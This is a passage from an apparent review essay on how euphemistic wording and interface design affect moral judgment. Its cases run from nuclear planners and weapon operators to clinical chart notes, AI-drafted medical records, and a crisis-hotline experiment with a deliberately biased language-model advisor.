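The more interesting part of the effect is therefore what remains when people know what the softened name refers to. Some of the effect remained in Walker and colleagues' fourth study, and in the bribery and fraud experiments, where the name was openly translated. In the Ohio experiments, everyone had the same description and the name still made a difference. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because people who read "torture" rated the practices as more severe, and some may have assumed cruelties that the article didn't mention. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), who reviewed research on linguistic framing, point out that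 people can always reframe an issue for themselves. The bribery results suggest that people do this incompletely, even when they are given the translation.

When a screen shows only the soft term, the operator should get its full effect, both the misunderstanding and any effect beyond it. A new call screener in Allegheny County who sees "screen-in" has to imagine the investigator, the knock on the door and the questions to the children. An experienced screener who has gone on such visits already knows those details and should be less affected by the term, unless repetition has dulled their impact in the way Bandura describes.

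Participants in these studies read the description of the act because the researchers placed it in front of them. If an interface put the description behind a link that operators rarely open, most operators would be like the participants who saw only the softened term. Replacing a soft term with a blunt one is different from describing the act, and a blunt term can also mislead if it suggests something worse than what will actually happen.

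### Tests of what people do

Writers on moral disengagement usually cite a much older behavioural experiment, which Edward Diener and four colleagues published in 1975 as *Effects of Altered Responsibility, Cognitive Set, and Modeling on Physical Aggression and Deindividuation*. Bandura cites it as showing that people behave much more aggressively when assaulting someone is given a sanitized label than when it is called "aggression".

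That summary makes the study sound like an experiment on vocabulary, but the study's title names three influences on aggression: responsibility, the example set by someone else, and "cognitive set", the way participants came to think about the task as a whole. The label falls under cognitive set. Changing that set involves more than changing a word, because it can alter what people believe the task is for and what they think the experimenter expects of them.

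The study was also mainly about deindividuation, the idea that people lose their restraint when they lose their sense of themselves as individuals, for instance in a crowd. Two years later, Diener (1977) reviewed the research in *Deindividuation* and concluded that it had failed to confirm deindividuation as a cause of antisocial behaviour. This doesn't refute the study's result about labels, but that result is weak support for a claim about a single field on a screen and deserves the same caution as Bandura's 1975 shock experiment.

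A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the word much better, though with much lower stakes. In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) gave 567 people a choice between keeping 50 cents and letting a stranger have it. The payments were real and the stranger had no say. The instructions came in six versions that differed only in the verb used for the choice: "steal", "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost".

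Overall, 14.1 percent of participants let the stranger have the money, compared with 29.5 percent when the verb was "steal" and 5.0 percent when it was "boost". "Steal" differed significantly from every other verb, including "take", for which the published coefficients imply about 15 percent. Most of the other verbs did not differ reliably from one another. The result for "torture" was similar, in that one condemning word changed behaviour and the other words had roughly the same effect as each other.

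Capraro and Vanzo then asked 221 other people how wrong or right each option was. The more these ratings differed between the two options under a given verb, the more often the first group had been generous. This supports the view that the verbs influenced choices through moral judgment. Alternatively, "steal" may have influenced choices by conveying that the 50 cents belonged to someone else, which the instructions otherwise left open.

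*Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports a related experiment that compared moral labels with neutral letters, which are closer to how software codes its options. In the game, each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if they both cooperate. Players cooperated more when the options had moral labels. They also paid more often to punish partners who had exploited them, and this increase included hypocritical punishment by players who had themselves exploited their partners.

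### From a reader to an operator

The largest gap between these studies and a decision tool is that an operator approves an act instead of reading about one. Capraro and Vanzo's game partly closes this gap, since participants made the choice and a stranger bore the cost. *The Effects of Euphemism Usage in Business Contexts* (Rittenburg, Gladney and Stephenson, 2016) also partly closes it, by asking participants what they would do themselves. When a business practice was described euphemistically, they were more likely to call it appropriate and to say they would do it. Oversight by a manager changed what participants intended to do but did not significantly change their attitude. If that holds for operators, a supervisor might restrain them without changing how they see the act.

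A softer name can also change how an operator feels about an act without changing the decision to approve or refuse it. In the French study, calling a bribe a "soft commission" raised its rating by almost half a point, but the share of people who would sign a petition fell only from 53 to 50 percent. Most people presumably considered a bribe so wrong that a softer name made no practical difference. Wording probably matters mainly in borderline cases, which decision tools often send to operators.

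Repeated exposure to softened wording might weaken or strengthen its effect. Gorodnicheva and colleagues' participants each judged 40 plain and 40 softened stories in one session, and their average judgments of the two kinds still differed. But the averages don't show whether the effect faded during the session, and one session is short compared with a year in a job. The difference was unrelated to how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, which the researchers had expected to protect them.

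Operators also know where the terms they use come from. Walker's participants read statements from an unknown speaker, and Walker thinks knowing the speaker's interests might have helped them judge. But that knowledge could also make their judgment worse. In the thesis, Democrats and Republicans rated speakers who used their own side's vocabulary as more trustworthy and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally, and they distrusted the other side's vocabulary. Operators probably respond to an employer's terms more as they would to their own side's vocabulary, at least if they like where they work.

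Staff may also have good reasons for the terms they use. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury*, a conceptual paper, discusses words such as "observation" and "containment", which have legitimate clinical meanings on psychiatric wards. Patients, however, have described constant supervision as profoundly coercive, and the paper argues that the clinical term can replace any account of what the patient goes through. It does not test whether nurses who say "observation" behave differently from those who use another word. A ward could hardly drop the term, but it could add a line describing what the patient will experience.

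The effect of a soft word depends on whose act it describes. In the bribery and fraud experiments, readers wanted less punishment when a euphemism described the wrongdoing. An operator who decides on sanctions would presumably be more lenient towards a "soft commission" than towards a "bribe". A mild name for the sanction itself should make it easier to impose. If both effects carry over to operators, the harsh term "perpetrator" and the mild term "screen-in" in Allegheny County would both make operators more likely to send an investigator.

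## Abstract vocabulary among nuclear planners and weapon operators

Participants in the euphemism experiments read softened terms for only a few minutes, whereas Carol Cohn spent a year among people who used such terms every day and learned to use them herself. Her account, *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), is the best-known description of how a professional vocabulary can affect the person who uses it.

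### A year among the defence intellectuals

In the summer of 1984, Cohn and 47 other college teachers attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy. Their lecturers were civilians who moved between universities, think tanks and government and supplied the theory behind American nuclear policy. Cohn then stayed for a year at a university centre on defence technology and arms control to learn how they could discuss nuclear war so calmly. She went to lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at different stages of their training. She found many of the men charming, funny and decent, so she couldn't explain their calm as cold-bloodedness.

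A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, although blast also kills people. A "surgically clean" strike would supposedly destroy the enemy's weapons and command centres and little else, but official estimates of the deaths from one ranged from 2 million to 50 million. The analysts scorned President Reagan's euphemism for the MX missile, "the Peacekeeper", but used their own for the same missile, "damage limitation weapon".

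Cohn had expected the language to be bland and was surprised to enjoy it. Nearly everyone she observed, hawk or dove, took pleasure in words like "slick'ems", the term for submarine-launched cruise missiles. The more of these conversations she joined, the less nuclear war frightened her. She says this was because the terms were abstract, learning them took up her attention, and mastering them felt a little like mastering the weapons.

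Nuclear planners also described war from the position of the people who would use the weapons. Cohn compares two passages about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. In one, which draws on survivors' memories, hairless and faceless figures come screaming out of black dust. In the other, a general discusses how to maintain communications despite electromagnetic pulses and damaged equipment. Replacing the euphemisms in the second passage would not turn it into the first, because it is about equipment.

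### What Cohn could no longer say

For a while Cohn asked questions in ordinary English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed the questions were. When she switched to terms such as "escalation dominance" and "subholocaust engagements", they answered at length, but she could no longer raise what worried her. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist, and the nearest available term, "strategic stability", refers to a balance between numbers and types of weapons.

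She then found it hard to keep her concerns in mind even when she wasn't speaking. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without once thinking of the people they would burn. Once, she got excited about a new strategic argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first. A day or two later, she was horrified at how absorbed she had become in military reasons, as though the moral ones were not enough.

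Cohn doubts that replacing "collateral damage" with "mass murder" would change much, because the planners' theory itself counted weapons and not people. She quotes a 1985 article about a world in which each missile carries a single warhead. Destroying one enemy silo takes roughly two warheads, so an attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one and "ends up worse off" than the country it attacked. That is correct if only missiles are counted, but the attacked country has absorbed perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions. If each missile carries ten warheads, one missile can destroy five, and under the same theory, which still leaves out the deaths, an attacker has an incentive to strike first.

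Decision tools can have the same problem. A plainer name for Allegheny County's risk score, for instance, would not change what the score forecasts.

### One witness, and then another

Cohn's account fits Bandura's theory unusually well. She ended the year as a critic of nuclear weapons, but during it she applied her own standards less often to what she was discussing, which is how Bandura thinks self-reproach fails. A rating scale would probably not detect this change, since she would presumably have condemned the burning of cities at any point in the year if asked.

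Cohn cannot isolate the effect of the words. The workshop came with a large honorarium, luxurious rooms, lunches beside prominent politicians, and lecturers who recalled what they had told President Kennedy. She says the thrill of being an insider did not come only from the language. Any newcomer's shock might also fade over a year, and she had no comparison with someone who spent a similar year at the centre discussing the same plans in plain English. She was a good witness to her own change because she arrived appalled and watched herself closely, but this may also have made her untypical.

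Colleen Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy, reports a similar change in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited* (2025). When she read Cohn as an undergraduate, the strategists somewhat repulsed her. Years later, she describes herself as "inoculated" to their language and has caught herself getting frustrated with outsiders who recoil from it. Her account is weaker than independent confirmation, because reading Cohn had taught her what to look for. Larkin also saw nuclear policy professionals nearly get into a fistfight over the civilian deaths that a "limited" exchange might cause, so the vocabulary had evidently not removed everyone's moral feelings.

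Neither Larkin nor Cohn shows that the language affects decisions. Larkin lists it as an open question whether sanitised terms make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. Cohn suspects that the jargon mostly justifies choices governments have made for other reasons. If she is right, the vocabulary might make planners more comfortable without changing their plans.

### Cummings's moral buffer, step by step

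Mary Cummings raised a similar concern about machines. Her article *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) considers weapons that need human input only when their goal changes, and swarms that need even less. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she extends the argument to any interface that can harm people, including medical ones.

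Cummings distinguishes moral disengagement, which is something a person does, from a moral buffer, which is an object or procedure that makes disengagement easier by coming between the person and the act. Examples of buffers include screens and automated recommendations.

Cummings's argument starts with the distance between operators and their targets. At the time, the US military had missiles that it could fire from more than 1,000 miles away and was developing others that operators could redirect in flight within minutes. Cummings thought this distance would probably weaken operators' sense of accountability. She relies on the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who holds that resistance to killing falls as distance grows, from hand-to-hand combat to artillery and bombing. According to Grossman, soldiers have often refused to kill at close quarters but almost never from far away. This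 is a historical observation, and the soldiers' situations differed in more than distance. Bomber crews also work as teams, face different dangers and cannot see individual victims.

The experimental support comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong shocks to a "learner" who made mistakes on a memory test. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Cummings reports that 70 percent of participants refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35 percent when the learner was elsewhere and out of contact. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of sight, because the 70 percent figure comes from a version in which participants also had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate. When the learner was only in the same room, 60 percent refused.

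Those are still large differences, and they are the best evidence for the first step. But Milgram changed what participants could see, hear and touch, and did not test softer words. His participants also had an experimenter urging them on. Applying the result to someone at a missile console is an analogy, although Milgram drew a similar one. He thought a bombardier could know that his weapons caused suffering without feeling anything about it.

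Cummings suggests that a computer may become another member of the working group, so that operators shift some of their responsibility onto it as they would onto colleagues. She considers this likely but not established, and calls for more research. She advises involving as few people as possible in each decision. Bandura's 1975 shock experiment, in which teams punished more harshly than individuals, gives some support to that advice. However, a smaller group also contains fewer people who might object.

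In the last step, the operator comes to treat the interface as an agent, and then as an authority. Airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" about their flight software, particularly when it acts without giving them much feedback. Cummings also cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The interviews show whom these students blame for mistakes, but they don't show that anyone becomes more willing to hurt people.

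Cummings's main example of this step is APACHE, a hospital tool that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, and its predictions are more reliable for groups than for individuals. Cummings worries that overworked staff could come to treat its output as the default and tell themselves that the computer had decided to withdraw life support. She gives no case in which this happened.

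The delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues comes close to testing this step. But because its simulated AI was always right, the experiment can't show whether an operator who feels less responsible would still object when the only available option is bad.

### A cheerful dog and two misread screens

Cummings describes a military tool for planning missile strikes whose help feature was a happy cartoon dog. She argues that the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning. She anticipates the objection that a friendly screen relieves stress, and answers that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to relieve it. Both views are plausible, but nobody in her account compared planners who had the dog with planners who didn't, so the example only illustrates the theory.

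Cummings's two military examples are better documented but fit her theory less well. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard, because they believed it was descending towards them when it was climbing. The display did not show its rate of climb or descent, so they had to work it out by comparing readings during combat. In the Iraq war, operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, and the system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Cummings sees deeper problems of responsibility behind both cases. But the *Vincennes* crew had a basic fact wrong, and the Patriot operators had confusing displays, poor training and almost no time. These problems could explain the accidents even if the operators cared no less about killing.

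The strongest experimental results in the 2006 paper also concern automation bias. In a flight simulation study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both commission and omission. This is a good reason to hold operators accountable, but it does not show whether accountability also makes them more reluctant to approve a harm they have understood correctly.

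Wording plays only a small part in the buffers Cummings describes. Her one clear verbal example is "distant punishment", a military term for killing from afar, which she calls a euphemism. The other buffers consist of distance, delegation and pictures, and most of them would remain even if a designer used blunt language throughout.

### Does distance make people think abstractly?

Cummings's argument would be stronger if distance alone made people think of others as abstractions. Construal-level theory, which is influential in social psychology, predicts something similar, that people think more abstractly about whatever is distant in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. For example, people think of love and celebration when a friend's wedding is a year away, but of what to wear when it is the next day.

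Studies conflict on whether distance makes people more lenient. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly when it was psychologically distant, contrary to what a moral buffer would do. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, repeated and varied the experiments and reached the opposite conclusion.

Žeželj and Jokić tried to settle the matter with four larger studies in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). Distance in time had no systematic effect. Social distance made judgments more extreme, as Eyal and colleagues had found. But when the researchers manipulated abstract thinking directly, it produced milder judgments, as Gong and Medin had found. This result is the closest of the four to abstract wording on a screen, and it is in the direction Cohn would expect.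 However, it is weak evidence because it comes from one study in a literature full of contradictions.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) has since also cast doubt on the more basic claim that distance produces abstraction. The study tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants imagined everyday actions as near or distant, then chose whether to describe each action by its purpose or by how a person carries it out. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers supporting the theory. The team modelled the tests of distance in time and space on specific earlier experiments, and adapted the same method for the other two kinds of distance.

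| Type of distance | Effect in the earlier experiment | Effect in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social closeness | none to compare | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | none to compare | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Only distance in time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was less than a tenth of the original size. People who imagined an action next year instead of tomorrow chose, on average, about a third of one more abstract description out of 19. The reversed effect of social closeness disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions tending to sound more pleasant.

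Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, which criticises the project for inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of time. Some of these criticisms may be fair, but the estimates hardly changed when Calderon and colleagues excluded the 17 percent of participants who had failed a comprehension check. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at a conference on improving psychological research, reported on a separate project in which 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate with samples two and a half times the original size.

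The 2026 experiments make it risky to assume that a remote operator will think abstractly just because the target is far away. They do not show that distance is morally irrelevant, because no participant harmed anyone or judged a harm. When the same team pretested its questionnaire, direct manipulations of abstract thinking shifted answers by 1.42 standard deviations, so people can readily think about an action abstractly. Distance does little to make them do so. In a decision tool, how the designers describe the case may matter more than how far away it is.

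### Operators who watch their targets

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with drone swarms, cites research in which drone operators' physical distance did not reliably bring moral or psychological distance. Drone crews work far from any danger, often through a screen that Grossman would count as a psychological buffer, but they may see people in intimate detail while being unable to help them. They also lack what the political scientist Christian Enemark has called "moral permission", the sense that one's own danger helps to justify killing.

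This is serious evidence against the simplest version of the moral buffer, but it doesn't refute Grossman. He claimed that soldiers rarely refuse to fire from a distance. An operator can kill as ordered and still suffer for it for years. On Bandura's account, self-reproach restrains people mostly before they act, so distress after a strike shows that an operator has a conscience, but not that it affected the decision. Researchers would need records of hesitation and refusal, as well as trauma, to find out whether it did. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article about soldiers who fight alongside autonomous weapons, describes research on the moral and psychological effects on those soldiers as sparse.

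Physical distance may matter less than what the operator can perceive, which would help reconcile the drone evidence with Milgram's. Milgram's remote participants were close to the learner by military standards but had almost no contact with him. A drone operator may be thousands of miles from a man and watch him for days, so a label such as "target" is only part of what the operator knows about him. An operator who approves names from a list has no such video, and the words on the screen may supply most of what he or she knows about the person. This is an inference, but it agrees with the euphemism experiments, in which wording had less effect on people who knew more about the act.

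Showing operators more of the harm can also put them at risk of moral injury. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility for civilian deaths in human-AI military teams, treats moral injury and moral disengagement as opposite failures. Disengaged operators feel too little responsibility, while morally injured ones take on more than their role warrants. The paper proposes that AI could limit the duration or severity of the disturbing material each operator sees and share the rest among a team. Cummings likewise accepts that soldiers, police and doctors need some emotional distance to do their jobs. But such a filter would hide some of the same cues that led Milgram's participants to refuse. An air force that installed it to protect its crews might also make strikes easier to approve, so it should measure the effects on both crew wellbeing and strike approvals.

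## Words about patients in medical records

Cohn could not separate the effect of the defence analysts' vocabulary from the effect of spending a year with them. Medicine allows a cleaner test, because researchers can give two groups of doctors different notes about the same patient. Reading a chart also closely resembles an operator's work, since the doctor has often never met the patient and may have little other information.

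### Two notes about Mr. R

In 2018, Anna Goddu and colleagues published *Do Words Matter?*, an experiment with 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) at a large American teaching hospital. Each participant read one of two randomly assigned chart notes about Mr. R, a fictional 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. He had come to the emergency department during such an attack. Both notes contained the same medical facts.

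The researchers built the stigmatizing note from phrases in real charts at the same hospital. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) quotes one line: "He is narcotic-dependent and in our emergency department frequently." In the stigmatizing note, Mr. R is "insisting" that his pain is "still a 10", while in the neutral note he still has 10/10 pain. He "refuses" his oxygen mask in the first note and is "not tolerating" it in the second. The stigmatizing note also quotes him as having pain "all up in my arms and legs", which Wilfand and Grubbs (2026), in *Beyond Words*, take as a signal of race and class. These phrases invite doubt or contempt without comparing him to an animal or a machine.

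On a scale of attitudes towards the patient from 7 to 35, readers of the stigmatizing note scored 20.3 and readers of the neutral note scored 25.1. Only the residents, who made up 43.5 percent of the sample, chose his treatment. They first picked one of four drug options, from ketorolac, a non-opioid, to 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. They then read a nurse's entry from an hour later and decided what to do next. On a combined scale from 2 to 7, where higher means more intensive pain treatment, they averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one.

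That gap is about an eighth of the scale. Mr. R was imaginary, but choosing a dose for a patient in pain is part of a resident's job, so this is better evidence about professionals than most of the euphemism experiments. It is less precise about the effect of wording, because the notes differed in about 20 places and some of the differences were extra details, such as his girlfriend's shoes on the bed and a request for a bus token. The neutral note was also sometimes more informative. In place of the line about narcotics, it states that he has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them.

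The residents may have given less medicine because they believed the patient was in less pain. The word "insisting" suggests that the colleague at the bedside had doubts, which a reader might reasonably take as evidence. The attitude scale doesn't show whether the residents also cared less, because four of its seven items are predictions, such as whether the patient is likely to exaggerate discomfort or abuse drugs. When later asked what in the note conveyed an attitude, many readers could point to the loaded phrases, including readers who had already judged the patient by them. A prompt to look for such phrases before prescribing might therefore help, though the experiment didn't test one.

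In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 366 students from three Chicago-area medical schools. The students read about an invented patient in opioid withdrawal, and those who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment. The wording explained only about 1.3 percent of the variation in their choices. Students who had been taught more about addiction chose better treatment, although their attitudes were no more positive. Knowing what to prescribe may therefore matter more than how a doctor feels about the patient.

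Both experiments changed many phrases at once, whereas Kelly and Westerhoff's 2010 experiment changed a single term, which isolates the effect of wording much better. Mental health professionals who read about a "substance abuser" were more likely to hold the patient culpable and favour a punitive response than those who read about someone "having a substance use disorder". However, the experiment measured their opinions, not how they treated patients.

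### How an impression becomes a fact

Suppose a doctor writes that a patient "claims" to be in severe pain. Another doctor copies the paragraph into the next note, and a third shortens it to "drug-seeking". Later readers can't easily tell who formed the impression, when, or whether anyone checked it. A summarising tool that repeats the phrase would present one person's doubt as part of the patient's history. A tool that turns the chart into a risk score could hide that doubt, because the operator would see only a number.

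Two residents in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* described "copy-forward", the practice of copying old text into new notes, as a way of spreading bias and stigma. Axios' *Language in medical records may be due for an update* (2022) reports a study which found that Black patients' charts were over 2.5 times as likely as white patients' to contain negative descriptors such as "resistant". The researchers thought later notes were likely to repeat these descriptors, which is a reasonable expectation but not a count of how often copying happens.

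Some labels stay in a patient's record after they stop being true. *Digital Tattoos in Infectious Diseases Management* calls these labels "digital tattoos". For example, a record that a patient carries drug-resistant bacteria can lead staff to keep isolating that patient needlessly. The paper concludes that it is often more harmful to keep these labels than to remove those that are unverified or mistaken.

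Few doctors have time to trace a label back to its source. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), one patient in five arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick*. In that study, language models condensed notes with a median length of nearly 3,000 words into summaries of about 330. A summary that short can easily omit an attribution such as "according to the night doctor."

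### Models that draft, summarise and screen notes

Some hospitals now use "ambient" AI tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections drafted by two such tools with the versions that clinicians at one Californian health system signed. They searched both versions for 251 terms that earlier researchers had listed as stigmatizing. At least one of these terms appeared in 21.4 percent of the drafts and 24.0 percent of the signed versions. Clinicians removed a listed term from about a quarter of the drafts that had one, and added one to 8.2 percent of all sections.

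The overall rates are a poor guide to stigma, because the list includes ordinary clinical words. "Control" and "believes" made up more than half of the matches in the drafts, and doctors routinely write about the control of blood pressure or blood sugar. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) used a much narrower list and found stigmatizing language in only 1 in 40 hospital admission notes. The results for individual words in the Californian study are more informative.

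| Term | Times clinicians removed it | Times clinicians added it |
|---|---|---|
| "control" | 1,101 | 831 |
| "believes" | 619 | 481 |
| "aggressive" | 98 | 88 |
| "declined" | 229 | 593 |
| "reluctant" | 35 | 134 |
| "refused" | 12 | 109 |
| "states" | 67 | 1,176 |

Clinicians also added "apparently" 853 times, but it was not among the 30 terms they removed most often. So they added more words of doubt and refusal to the drafts than they removed. One likely reason is that the tools work from conversations with patients, and doctors rarely call a patient a "poor historian" to their face. Zhou and colleagues didn't check the recordings, so they cannot tell whether the tools introduced stigmatizing terms or softened what people had said.

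There is less evidence about summaries. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that models trained on human notes may perpetuate the language in them, but does not measure whether they do. In the 2025 summarization study, physicians checked notes and model-written summaries for stigmatizing language. They agreed unanimously on whether it was present for 61 percent of the notes and 87 percent of the summaries. These figures show how often the physicians agreed, not how often the models kept or dropped a term. The physicians' disagreement over the other 39 percent of notes makes it hard to decide what a detector should flag.

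Detectors have performed unevenly. ChatGPT found only about half of the stigmatizing language in 140 notes from two urban hospitals, according to Columbia University School of Nursing's *Columbia Nursing Study Shows AI Can Help Remove Bias from Patient Records*. It was much better at rewriting, scoring between 2.7 and 3.0 out of 3 for respectful and medically accurate wording. Xavier, Carrington and Lambert (2026), in *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models*, tested two small models on 3,643 notes. The models were 69 percent accurate on emergency notes and 56 percent accurate on plan-of-care notes, according to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026). They often mistook neutral descriptions of complex illness for judgmental language. Larger models would probably do better, but a detector needs context as well as a list of words.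 For example, Recovery Research Institute's *An innovative method to track stigmatizing language in addiction treatment clinical notes* notes that "alcoholic" is discouraged as a label for a person but accepted in the diagnosis "alcoholic cirrhosis".

The wording of a chart can also sway a model that reads it to recommend treatment. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They inserted up to 21 stigmatizing phrases into each case without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. All nine models shifted towards recommending less care, and even a single stigmatizing sentence changed their decisions significantly. Language that cast doubt on symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. The wording affected decisions far more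 than the patient's race, gender or age did, so a fairness test that changes only those details would miss most of the problem.

The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Letting the most affected model for each condition reason at length reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. Asking the same model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding helped less. ChatGPT earned high marks for rewriting, but a model that rewrites phrases well can still leave in the ones it fails to notice.

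No published study appears to have measured whether a model-written draft or summary changes how clinicians treat patients. Goddu and Sheth tested clinicians in training on notes written by people, while Huang and colleagues tested the models' own choices. Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply by having a model summarise each of Mr. R's two notes, giving residents one summary or the other, and checking whether the difference in pain treatment remains.

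### What neutral wording can leave out

Some clinicians worry that a campaign against stigmatizing words will deprive them of information. Axios describes the argument that "the patient claims" separates what a patient has said from what a clinician has verified. That distinction is worth keeping, but "the patient reports" also conveys it and implies less suspicion.

Other rewrites lose more information. In one of Huang and colleagues' paired examples, a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" becomes one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The neutral version makes this sound rarer, and a doctor deciding whether to renew the prescription needs to know how often it happens. In another pair, "poor effort" in a test of movement becomes movement "limited by discomfort". This replaces one explanation with another, and only someone who watched the test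 can say which is right.

Surveys about patients' access to their notes suggest that clinicians leave things out when they worry about how a note will read. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* cites a survey in which about half of American primary care physicians reported dropping terms such as "non-compliant" or changing how they recorded sensitive information. Those changes may be an improvement, but in Swedish surveys, 22 percent of mental health clinicians and 67 percent of oncologists admitted writing less candid notes. Family doctors in *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* described withholding possible diagnoses and other thoughts that would help the next doctor. A few clinicians in *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* left out sensitive matters, including suicidality. These clinicians were responding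 to patients reading their notes, not to a rule about vocabulary, but a hospital that scored its staff on stigmatizing language could get the same result, since the easiest way to pass is to write less.

Goddu and colleagues accept that concerns about drug misuse or missed treatment belong in the chart, but object to the value judgments that come with them. In practice, avoiding those judgments means replacing a label with a more exact account. "Ran out of oxycodone nine days early in March and again in May" is more useful and less insulting than "overuses".

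Staff may need to know about a patient's history of violence before they have time to read an account of it, so many hospitals attach a behavioral flag to the patient's record, which may appear as an alert when someone opens it. Many of the nurses in *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* found flags a helpful reminder to be careful, though the study also warns that racial bias can affect who gets a flag and how staff read it. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* found that Black youths in a pediatric emergency department were more likely to get a high-aggression flag than white youths with similar scores on an aggression assessment.

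*Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* reports that flagged patients were less likely to be admitted to hospital and more likely to leave against medical advice. The flag may have changed how staff treated them, or the behaviour that led to it may explain both results. Deleting the flags would put staff in danger, so it would be better to add the date and circumstances of the incident. A nurse would treat a patient who hit someone last week differently from one who did so years ago while delirious with a fever.

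UNC School of Medicine's *Tip Sheet Language and OUD* (2023), a guide to writing about opioid use disorder, has clinicians check whether any text they copied is stigmatizing, and whether they can paraphrase it or must keep it as written. A clinician can often answer these questions by asking the patient. A language model that cleans up old notes has only the text. If the first doctor wrote "poor effort" about a man who was in pain, politer wording will not correct the mistake.

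## Crisis calls and the difference between an instruction and a warning flag

The behavioral flags in hospital records leave the response to the staff, but software can also recommend one. A prescriptive recommendation tells the operator what to do, such as "call the police". A descriptive flag marks a feature of the case, such as a risk of violence, and leaves the action to the operator. Both can come from the same calculation, so a designer can switch between them without changing the model. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the choice matters.

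### Eight calls to a hotline

The experiment ran online in 2021 with 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or contact the police in each case. Participants were told to contact the police only if the man might turn violent. Either mistake could be serious, since a violent patient may injure a medical crew and police may endanger a nonviolent patient.

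The researchers randomly varied whether the man was described as Caucasian or African-American, and whether he was identified as Muslim or his religion was not mentioned. A baseline group of 210 people decided without any advice. Everyone else received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The unbiased version was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. The researchers had trained the biased version, using only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants did not know that the advice might be biased.

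Of the participants, 394 saw prescriptive advice ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and the other 350 saw a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model's output favoured medical help, the prescriptive groups saw a recommendation to call for it and the descriptive groups saw no flag.

The instructions gave anyone who believed the flag a reason to call the police, so the flag and the recommendation supported the same action. But the formats differed in more than wording, because people in the descriptive groups saw nothing from the model on calls it classified as safe, while those in the prescriptive groups got a recommendation on every call.

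### What the biased advice did

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police on African-American or Muslim men. For example, if participants called the police on 30 percent of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police on about 40 percent of African-American men.

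| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American v. Caucasian | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
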